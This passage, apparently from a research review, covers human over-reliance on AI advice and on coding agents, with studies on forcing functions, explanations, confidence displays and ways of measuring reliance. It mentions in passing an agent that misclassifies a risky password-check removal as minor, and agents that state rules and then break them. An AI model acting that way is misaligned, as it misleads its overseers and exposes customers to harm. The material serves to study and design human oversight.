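The low rates don't contradict the trial with analysts, because a conversation in which an analyst adopts the agent's choice of statistical method would count as healthy in this study, and probably would be. The study also didn't vary or measure how clearly people understood who was in control. In some of the worst conversations, there was little doubt about who was in control, because the user had knowingly given the AI authority by asking it for orders.

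### What makes people follow too far

Ibrahim and colleagues say reliance depends on three judgements: how likely the AI is to be right, how likely the person is to be right without it, and how much a mistake would matter. A confident tone or a good record makes the AI seem more likely to be right, and a lack of expertise should lower people's confidence in their own answers. Other possible causes they list include flattery, humanlike language and not enjoying hard thinking.

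Two earlier experiments help to assess these causes. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them an AI search system to use. When the system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

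| Possible cause | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A good record | Dell'Acqua's recruiters more often followed the AI with the higher stated accuracy | Fairly strong for following more, weak for deciding worse |
| Fluent confidence | Kim and colleagues varied the wording and people's agreement changed | Moderate, from an older system |
| The AI speaks first | The agent usually did so in the analyst trial, but nobody varied the order | Suggestive |
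| Low expertise | Dratsch and colleagues found a large difference, the analyst trial no reliable one | Mixed |
| Time pressure | Argument by Ibrahim and colleagues from people's limited time and attention | Weak |

Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was, which is not quite the same as letting them see its record build up over months of use. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. They had seen dozens of harmless requests by then, but they may also have been tired or bored.

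The idea that speaking first matters comes from research on anchoring, which finds that people's later judgements shift towards the first number or proposal they see. KIberblick explains the analysts' behaviour this way. The explanation fits participants who had formed no view of their own, but it can't account for those who switched sides, because they had taken a position before the agent gave its own. The next section covers designs that test the effect of order more directly by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

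The results on expertise may conflict less than they seem to. Experience offers some protection where there is a right answer to recognise, because an experienced radiologist can see that a suggested classification doesn't fit the image, but it offers less when both options are good. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in the analyst trial. However, 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Computer assistance can also harm experts more than less skilled people. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are very few, but a plausible reason is that they would have found those cancers unaided and doubted what they saw when the computer didn't mark it.

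Time pressure could plausibly matter a great deal to a developer whose shop is offline. But it can't be necessary for over-reliance, because the analysts typically spent 65 minutes on one analysis and had time to ask the agent to argue against its own proposal.

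## Reducing over-reliance

Time to question an agent doesn't help people who never question it. Some remedies for over-reliance make people think before they accept an answer, some make the answer easier to check, and some change what the AI offers. A good remedy leads people to reject more wrong advice and still accept right advice. If people reject more of both, the remedy has replaced over-reliance with under-reliance.

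The experiments on these remedies varied when people saw the AI's answer, what came with it, or what they had to do before accepting it, but none varied how clearly people understood who was in control.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists interrupt quick judgements and a doctor may have to name another possible diagnosis before accepting the first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice with designs that made people request the AI's answer, wait for it, or give their own answer first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI's answer came with an explanation, but they rated the most effective designs worst. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

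In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a version of this with a language model. Students in a data science course wrote a short proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another misinterpreted possible results. The 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a random half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

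| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for students who did not accept all eight | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

The drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions was statistically significant, but the other two differences in acceptance were not. Many of the students' reasons had little substance. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed one with the same comment, "Not really necessary". The requirement may have worked mainly by slowing students down, though the experiment can't show this.

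Writing a reason took about 22 seconds per suggestion. That was worthwhile when half the suggestions were flawed, but a good assistant makes far fewer mistakes. If 5 in 100 suggestions were flawed, a 24-point drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions would keep out about one of them, and writing reasons for all 100 would take about 37 minutes. If people also became 1.3 points less likely to accept sound suggestions, they would lose as many good ones as they avoided bad ones. The study was too small to rule out a 1.3-point drop. Written reasons therefore make sense for a change to the web shop's password check, but not for corrections to its spelling.

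A forced question can also be about an agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

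People accepted flawed work least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the "what if" questions (p = 0.008), yet they rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, so the evidence that questions about assumptions reduce over-reliance is weaker than the abstract suggests. In an analysis adjusted for people's traits, questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. But in that analysis the tasks with planted errors also appear easier than the others, which contradicts the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. The questions did not noticeably increase people's workload.

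Forcing can fail to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people assign to language models, warns that forcing can even worsen automation bias. One possible reason is that people get used to forced questions, as they do to permission requests.

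### Answering before the AI does

Someone who reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and the AI's answer can't anchor their first judgement. Their diagnosis also records what they thought before the AI influenced them. However, they may defend their own diagnosis when the AI's is right.

*Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, compares several ways to bring AI into medical decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses in four studies, each with 14 to 256 participants.

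| Procedure | Knee MRI | Heart traces | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Person sees the AI's answer from the start | 84 | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| Person answers, sees the AI's answer, then decides | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Second person settles disagreements (simulated) | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

In both studies that compared answering before seeing the AI's answer with seeing it from the start, people did worse when they had to answer first, by 7 points for knee scans and 16 for heart traces. This is evidence against making everybody answer first, but it doesn't show that doing so increases over-reliance. The AI was right more often than the people were, so anything that made them stick to their own answers could reduce accuracy, even if they also rejected more of its mistakes. However, people who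 saw the AI's answer from the start did better than the AI alone, so they weren't simply copying it.

Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will keep a right answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. People changed 46% of their initially right answers to wrong ones when the AI was wrong, and corrected 42% of their initially wrong answers when it was right. They were about as willing to give up a right answer as a wrong one. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people resisted wrong advice much more often, so the effect of answering first probably depends on how sure people are of their answer.

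The procedure requires two human judgements per case instead of one, and few people are likely to do this voluntarily. *ChatBench* (2025), which tests people together with chatbots, included a group that could consult the chatbot immediately, because that may be closer to how people use chatbots in real life.

The tie-break scheme described earlier, in which a second person settles disagreements, takes fewer judgements. People and the AI agreed on 68% of the knee scans, so the scheme would need an average of 1.32 judgements per scan. It did best on three of the four tasks but poorly on heart traces, where a second person reading alone was right only 54% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues simulated the scheme from existing judgements, so their results have the same limits as those of Berger and colleagues.

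### Explanations and the effort of checking

An explanation can show people where an AI went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, because people may take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a thesis based on a series of experiments, concludes that explanations by analogy, and explanations that people can discuss with the system, may cause over-reliance by giving people an illusion of understanding.

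*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

The earlier calculation for clarifying questions also shows why the effort of checking matters. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, L the time lost if a mistake gets through, and v the time needed to check. If a check catches every mistake, it saves time on average when

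v < (1 − p)L.

Suppose the agent's repair has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong repair would take an hour to fix. Checking it is then worth up to 3 minutes of the developer's time. If the agent explains the repair in a page of reasoning that takes ten minutes to follow, the developer saves time on average by skipping the check. If the agent instead points to the changed line and to a test that failed before the repair and passes now, the check may take a minute. Long explanations also add to the developer's workload.

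Hiding part of the solution to make people think can be counterproductive. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution.

People can also use flaws in an explanation as a warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. It proposes software that highlights contradictions for the reader. Such software would not help with an explanation that is consistent but wrong.

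Bad explanations may also cause under-reliance. Cabitza's group gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles, along with simulated chatbot answers. Six of the right answers came with explanations that fitted the answer but were irrelevant to the puzzle. Students did worse on these six puzzles than on those where both the answer and the explanation were right, although they were about as confident. The two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

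### Saying how sure the AI is

A statement of uncertainty can direct people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, and it improved accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier. Chen and colleagues also tested six kinds of support on their diabetes questions. Accuracy improved for people who saw the AI's confidence beside their own (p = 0.004), but not significantly for people whom the AI asked reflective questions (p = 0.302). Confidence levels are much quicker to read than reflective questions, but these results don't establish that they work better, because each group had 18 people and was compared with its own earlier answers.

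Confidence levels help only if they are accurate. If an AI often reports high confidence in wrong answers, displaying that confidence could increase over-reliance, and if it hedges everything, people may reject correct answers or ignore the hedging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a display that highlights uncertain parts of an answer, using the probabilities the model assigned to its words. However, a model can assign high probabilities to the words in a false sentence.

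Training may make this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. They suggest rewards that account for unwarranted certainty, but this is still a proposal.

A confidence level is little help when a decision has no right or wrong answer. The web shop's agent could report 99% confidence that its code will delete customers' data after a year without having a good reason to choose a year over thirty days.

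### Showing evidence for more than one answer

When an AI presents the case for several answers, people can weigh them. Cabitza's group tried two versions of this approach in studies that each had 16 orthopaedic doctors read spine X-rays.

In the first, doctors made a diagnosis and then saw three similar past cases with known diagnoses. Two cases supported the doctor's diagnosis and one contradicted it. The AI gave no diagnosis of its own. Doctors changed 16 of 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

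In the second, doctors received the AI's diagnosis, then saw a similar case it had got right and one it had got wrong, to make them consider whether to trust it this time. They changed about 4% of their diagnoses, more often for the worse, although the overall effect was again not significant. The more experienced doctors still found the extra cases more useful than the less experienced ones did. As with the "what if" questions, people's opinion of a remedy did not reliably indicate whether it worked.

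Rubegni and colleagues asked 11 radiologists in Switzerland to try two designs. One gave a single diagnosis to accept or reject. The other offered three or four possible diagnoses, with evidence for each. The radiologists rated the second as easier to fit into their work (5.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4) and both as equally easy to use. They said that diagnosis normally involves comparing possibilities, and many worried that ready answers would stop trainees from learning. The study didn't measure over-reliance or accuracy, but it gives good reason to think that professionals will accept some friction if it resembles the way they already reason.

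### Changing what the AI does

A model could adopt all of these remedies as part of its normal behavior, without a special interface. It could ask, "What would you choose, and why?" before giving its own view, and skip the question when little depends on the answer. It could also decline to choose between defensible options. For example, if a developer asked how long to keep customers' data, the model would give the case for each option and leave the choice to the developer.

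Both ideas would address the agent's habit in the analyst trial of stating its preference first, but the trial did not test them. However, a developer with no opinion may ask the agent which option it prefers, and the agent can still favour one by describing it first or at greater length. An agent that refuses to choose when one option is clearly better would also withhold useful advice.

The closest test appears in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), in which 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. An AI advised half of the participants on every decision. The researchers told the other half that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, but it displayed "No advice available." on two decisions chosen at random. The researchers measured how often participants changed their answers to follow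 the AI in the last two decisions.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% who rated their own expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups, but the drop for everyone else was not significant on its own. People who rated their own expertise highly also found the task less burdensome when the AI sometimes withheld advice.

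All the advice was right, so following it more often meant less under-reliance, and the experiment can't show how withholding advice affects over-reliance. The result also has another possible explanation. On the two decisions where the AI withheld advice from one group, it told the other group to choose a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Confident participants may have lost patience with these pointless suggestions, in which case better advice might have helped as much as withholding advice did.

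An AI could also adapt to what the user knows. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) gave models a profile of the user's strong and weak subjects and told them to intervene more in the weak ones. With the profile of a language-technology expert, the model intervened on 1 of 30 computing questions and all 30 medical and legal ones. With the profile of a literature professor, it intervened on all 30 computing questions. This shows that models can follow such a profile, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that users would rely on the AI more sensibly. The idea is most promising for people working just outside their own field, who may not notice that they can no longer judge the AI's answers.

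### Friction only where it is needed

If every step requires a written reason, people will soon write them carelessly. The students in Tao and colleagues' study needed 22 seconds per reason. At that rate, justifying 50 agent actions would take 18 minutes, while justifying only three risky ones would take about one minute. *Who Does What?* mentions such "selective frictions", and Ibrahim and colleagues propose an extra click or a warning at critical decision points.

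The evidence for this approach is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones, which suggests that people would be more attentive to requests if they saw fewer of them. But Anthropic didn't compare people who saw few requests with people who saw many.

The approach also depends on identifying the risky steps. If the agent classifies the removal of a password check as an ordinary edit, the developer gets no prompt and may even assume the change is safe because there was none. A fixed rule would be safer than relying on the agent's classification. The web shop could require a reason for every change that affects logins, payments or customers' data, including those the agent rates as minor.

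### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | What to try first | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that someone can check | Make the check quick, and require a written reason if a mistake would be serious | Experiments support both | Reasons take time, and a test can miss a fault |
| A judgement call | Write down a view first, then ask the AI for the case for each option | Mostly argument, with small studies of doctors | People may defend their first view |
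| A long agent run | Question the plan's assumptions at the start, then add friction only at risky steps | Mixed for plans, indirect for risky steps | A risky step may look ordinary |

For the login repair, the developer would ask for a test that reproduces the original fault and write down a reason before accepting any change to the password check. When an answer has to be right but is slow to check, as with a medical scan, having a second person judge it independently may be worth the extra time if that person is good at the task without AI.

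For the decision about customers' data, the developer could write "thirty days, because we rarely get complaints after that" before opening the agent. If the agent's arguments then change the developer's mind, the developer can use the note to see what changed and whether the agent supplied a new fact or only a confident opinion.

Before an overnight run, the developer could ask what the plan assumes, such as that nobody uses the old accounts it will delete. The deletion would still wait until morning, when the developer would have to give a reason for allowing it.

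## Testing whether a division of control works

A rule such as "give a reason before accepting a change to the password check" may prevent mistakes, make no difference or only slow everyone down. To find out which, the web shop has to compare what the developer and the agent achieve together under the rule with what each achieves alone.

### Person alone, AI alone and both together

The lead developer could run the test on faults that the shop has already repaired, because someone already knows what a good repair looks like:

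1. Choose the faults and define success before anyone knows who will repair which one.
2. Assign each fault at random to a developer alone, the agent alone, or a developer and the agent working under the rule. Use developers who haven't seen the fault before, and remove the old repair from any files the agent can read.
3. Record all the time a repair takes, including writing requests, reading the agent's work and fixing it.
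4. Have someone who doesn't know who made each repair grade it.
5. Note how serious each mistake would have been in the live shop.

This shows whether the arrangement as a whole works, but not whether clear control helps. Testing that would require the experiment suggested earlier, in which only a randomly chosen half of the developers receive a written rule.

Leaving out the AI-alone group can make a poor arrangement look good. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In the same set-up with pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and the two together scored 90%.

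Both results come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, which covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. They did 0.46 better than people alone where people were stronger than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

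These experiments mostly used older prediction programs, and in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave some parts to the AI. The averages therefore show the effect of giving people advice, but provide little evidence about other ways of dividing control.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure's margin of error (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the 2024 range, so it doesn't show that combinations have become worse. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That supports dividing the work, but the experiments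 that did so may also have differed in other ways.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included results for the AI working alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person improved on the AI. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which probably leaves out most work with the newest models. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

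### Switching and holding firm

If a developer and an agent together do worse than the agent alone, the developer may be rejecting good advice, accepting bad advice or both. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that separate these problems. For both, the person answers once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards.

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer) ÷ (cases where the person was wrong and the AI right)

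Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person keeps a right answer) ÷ (cases where the person was right and the AI wrong)

Both leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a person who keeps that answer may be relying on their own judgment or on the AI's.

Suppose a developer judges whether each of 100 code changes is safe. The developer and the agent are both right about 60 changes and both wrong about 10. Only the agent is right about 20, and only the developer about 10. Alone, the developer would get 70 right and the agent 80.

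After seeing the agent's answers, the developer switches in 16 of the 20 cases where the agent was right, and keeps their own answer in 3 of the 10 where it was wrong. Relative AI reliance is 16/20 = 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 3/10 = 0.3. If the developer leaves the other answers unchanged, the final score is 60 + 16 + 3 = 79. With the agent's help, the developer gets 9 more answers right, but the agent alone would have scored one higher.

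With A for relative AI reliance and S for relative self-reliance, the score in this example is

60 + 20A + 10S.

| What the developer does when they disagree | A | S | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Switches in 16 of 20, holds firm in 3 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 79 |
| Switches in all 20, holds firm in 7 of 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 87 |
| Always chooses the right answer | 1 | 1 | 90 |

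A developer who still switched in 16 of the 20 cases would have to refuse to switch in at least 5 of the 10 to do better than the agent.

Simpler measures can miss large differences. Alongside the two measures above, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Neither fraction would distinguish the developers who score 79 and 87, although one is much better at telling good advice from bad. Both developers end up agreeing with the agent on 93 changes, and both switch in 23 of 30 disagreements.

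The total score also gives every mistake the same weight. The developer who scores 79 prevents three of the agent's mistakes and introduces four new ones. If the three would have exposed customers' passwords and the four only delay harmless changes, the shop is better off with the developer involved. Leaving aside the time spent on the checks, the developer's involvement is worthwhile if each prevented mistake would have done more than 4/3 as much harm as each new one.

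Schemmer and colleagues used their measures in an experiment where 200 people judged hotel reviews with an AI that was deliberately wrong half the time. Without explanations, people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 30% of cases, and people who were initially right kept their answer against the AI's wrong one in 72%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised correct switching to 39%, though this was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and left the other rate about the same. Final accuracy was 54% without the highlighting and 56% with it, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the apparent change was in how often people accepted correct advice.

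A higher overall score for "appropriate reliance" doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more of the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2 to 4 points. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them catch mistakes.

Asking people to answer first can itself lower their scores, as in the study of heart traces described earlier. A fair test therefore needs another group that uses the agent normally, though only that group's final results can be scored.

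Small samples are another problem. If a developer holds firm in 3 of 10 cases where the developer was right and the agent wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 such cases. An agent that is right 99% of the time would have to judge at least 8,000 changes to produce that many, so a test of relative self-reliance with a strong agent usually has to include planted errors.

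Test results also depend on who takes part. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. Results from people who had never repaired a login page would poorly predict how the shop's developers would treat the agent's advice.

### When no answer is wrong

Neither measure works for a decision such as how long to keep customers' data, because there is no right answer to switch to. The lead developer can still measure how much the agent's opinion changes the choice.

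As in the trial with analysts, the agent would favour one option, a year, with a random half of the developers and the other, thirty days, with the rest. The flip rate, which Herdagdelen and colleagues used in that trial, is

(share choosing option A when the AI leans to A) − (share choosing option A when the AI leans to B).

If option A is a year and 86% of each group agree with the agent, then 86% choose a year in the first group, where the agent favours a year, and 14% choose it in the second, where the agent favours thirty days. The flip rate is the difference, 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. If 90% chose a year in both groups, the flip rate would be zero, even though 90% of the first group agreed with the agent.

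A high flip rate doesn't show that people were wrong to listen. The lead developer could also give a third and fourth group the same arguments in a memo from a colleague. If the memo persuaded people just as often, the arguments would probably explain the effect better than special deference to AI.

The flip rate is most useful for comparing two ways of working. If writing down a view before opening the agent protects people's judgement, those who do so should have a lower flip rate than those who don't. The comparison needs many decisions, since with 50 independent choices on each side, a result of 72 points would still be uncertain by about 14 points either way. The shop must also be able to accept any of the options, and participants should learn afterwards that the agent's opinion was assigned.

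### Measuring the other four failures

Over-reliance is only one of the ways shared control can fail. The other four need measures of their own:

| Failure | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Role ambiguity | Ask the developer and the agent separately who owns each decision, and count the mismatches | Both may give the same wrong answer |
| Control conflict | Count the changes that one party makes and the other reverses without agreement, per 100 changes | The developer may have given up objecting |
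| Cognitive overload | Divide the time needed to read the agent's output by the time available | Some output needs no reading, and some needs much more than reading |
| Disengagement | Plant errors and count how many the developer stops | The developer may lack the skill to recognise them |

For role ambiguity, the lead developer could use the list of six decisions for the login repair to check whether the developer and the agent agree on who owns each one. If they disagree on two, the mismatch rate is 33%. Comparing their answers with the written list would show where both are wrong. The agent's answers also need to be checked against its settings and actions, because an agent can state a rule correctly and then break it. It is best to ask before anything goes wrong, because people may later revise their memory of who was responsible.

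Version history makes reversals easy to find, but someone has to read them to tell conflicts from ordinary corrections, such as fixing a spelling mistake in the agent's code. A developer who restores the same file three times is probably in conflict with the agent.

The amount of text alone is enough to estimate overload. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed used earlier, 12,000 words take about 50 minutes to read. If the developer has 30 minutes for review, the ratio of reading time to available time is about 1.7, and anything above 1 means they can't read everything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison and found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all the output of their Claude agents. This doesn't show that the employees felt overloaded, but it does show that they couldn't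 read it all and still do their other work as before.

Planting errors is the most direct way to test supervision. The web shop could model its test on Anthropic's test with dangerous commands and plant faults in a copy of its site, such as a removed password check or a deletion from the wrong table. Some faults should come early in a session and some late, to show whether the developer's attention fades. The shop also has to count how many good changes the developer rejects.

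A developer who catches few errors could be inattentive, have too much to read, trust the agent too much or not understand the code. To narrow this down, a tester can later give the developer similar changes and say that some contain faults. If the developer finds 9 out of 10 faults when told to look, but stopped only 3 out of 10 during ordinary work, not understanding the code is an unlikely explanation. Repeating the test with fewer changes to review would show whether overload was the cause.

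Even a developer who catches all 10 planted errors could be missing up to about a quarter of such errors in the long run. Staff should know that the shop sometimes plants errors, though not when, but knowing this may make them more watchful than usual.

### Why people's own estimates are not enough

Developers can be very wrong about whether an agent helps them, so asking them is an unreliable substitute for a test, though a much easier one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, showed this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks first, and each task was then randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.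 When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The trial relied on the developers' own records of how long each task took, so it doesn't show that all self-reports are unreliable. The developers could time a task they had just done, but they couldn't judge how long it would have taken without AI, which is the information a random comparison group provides. The trial varied access to AI, not the clarity of control, so it also can't show whether unclear roles contributed to the delay.

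The 19% figure no longer describes current tools. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second experiment using newer AI, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, but METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

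METR regards the new figures as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged some developers from taking part. It was also harder to measure how long tasks took, because developers did other work while their agents ran.

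The web shop would face the same problems. It could reduce them by giving everyone a fixed set of tasks, so that nobody can hold any back. It could also record both how long each repair takes and how much time the developer actively spends on it, because an agent that takes an hour but needs five minutes of attention may still be a good choice.

People now estimate much larger gains. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest change in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains. The tools have improved a lot, so a large gain is plausible, but the survey can't establish its size.

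Asking people only about control can also miss whether they feel the work is theirs. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) asked eight colleagues at Google DeepMind to try a tool that shows its assumptions before it makes a picture, story or video. Participants rated four feelings from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 for no change. Sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results, scored 4.1, and control over the creative process scored 3.9. Ownership of the work scored only 3.2, and authorship, the willingness to claim public credit for it, scored 2.8.

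These scores come from eight people with no comparison group, so they can't show that the tool increased anyone's sense of control. Wang and Pushkarna also point out that a person's sense of agency doesn't reliably match who contributed what, which is consistent with the trial with analysts.

Even answers to direct questions about reliance predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Following advice more often also doesn't necessarily mean following more bad advice.

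Ratings are still the best way to learn whether people find an arrangement frustrating or feel shut out of their own work, either of which may lead them to abandon the arrangement. Before showing developers the measured results, the web shop could ask them how much in control they felt and how much time they thought the agent saved. A developer who felt fully in control but missed most of the planted errors would have good reason to change how they supervise the agent.
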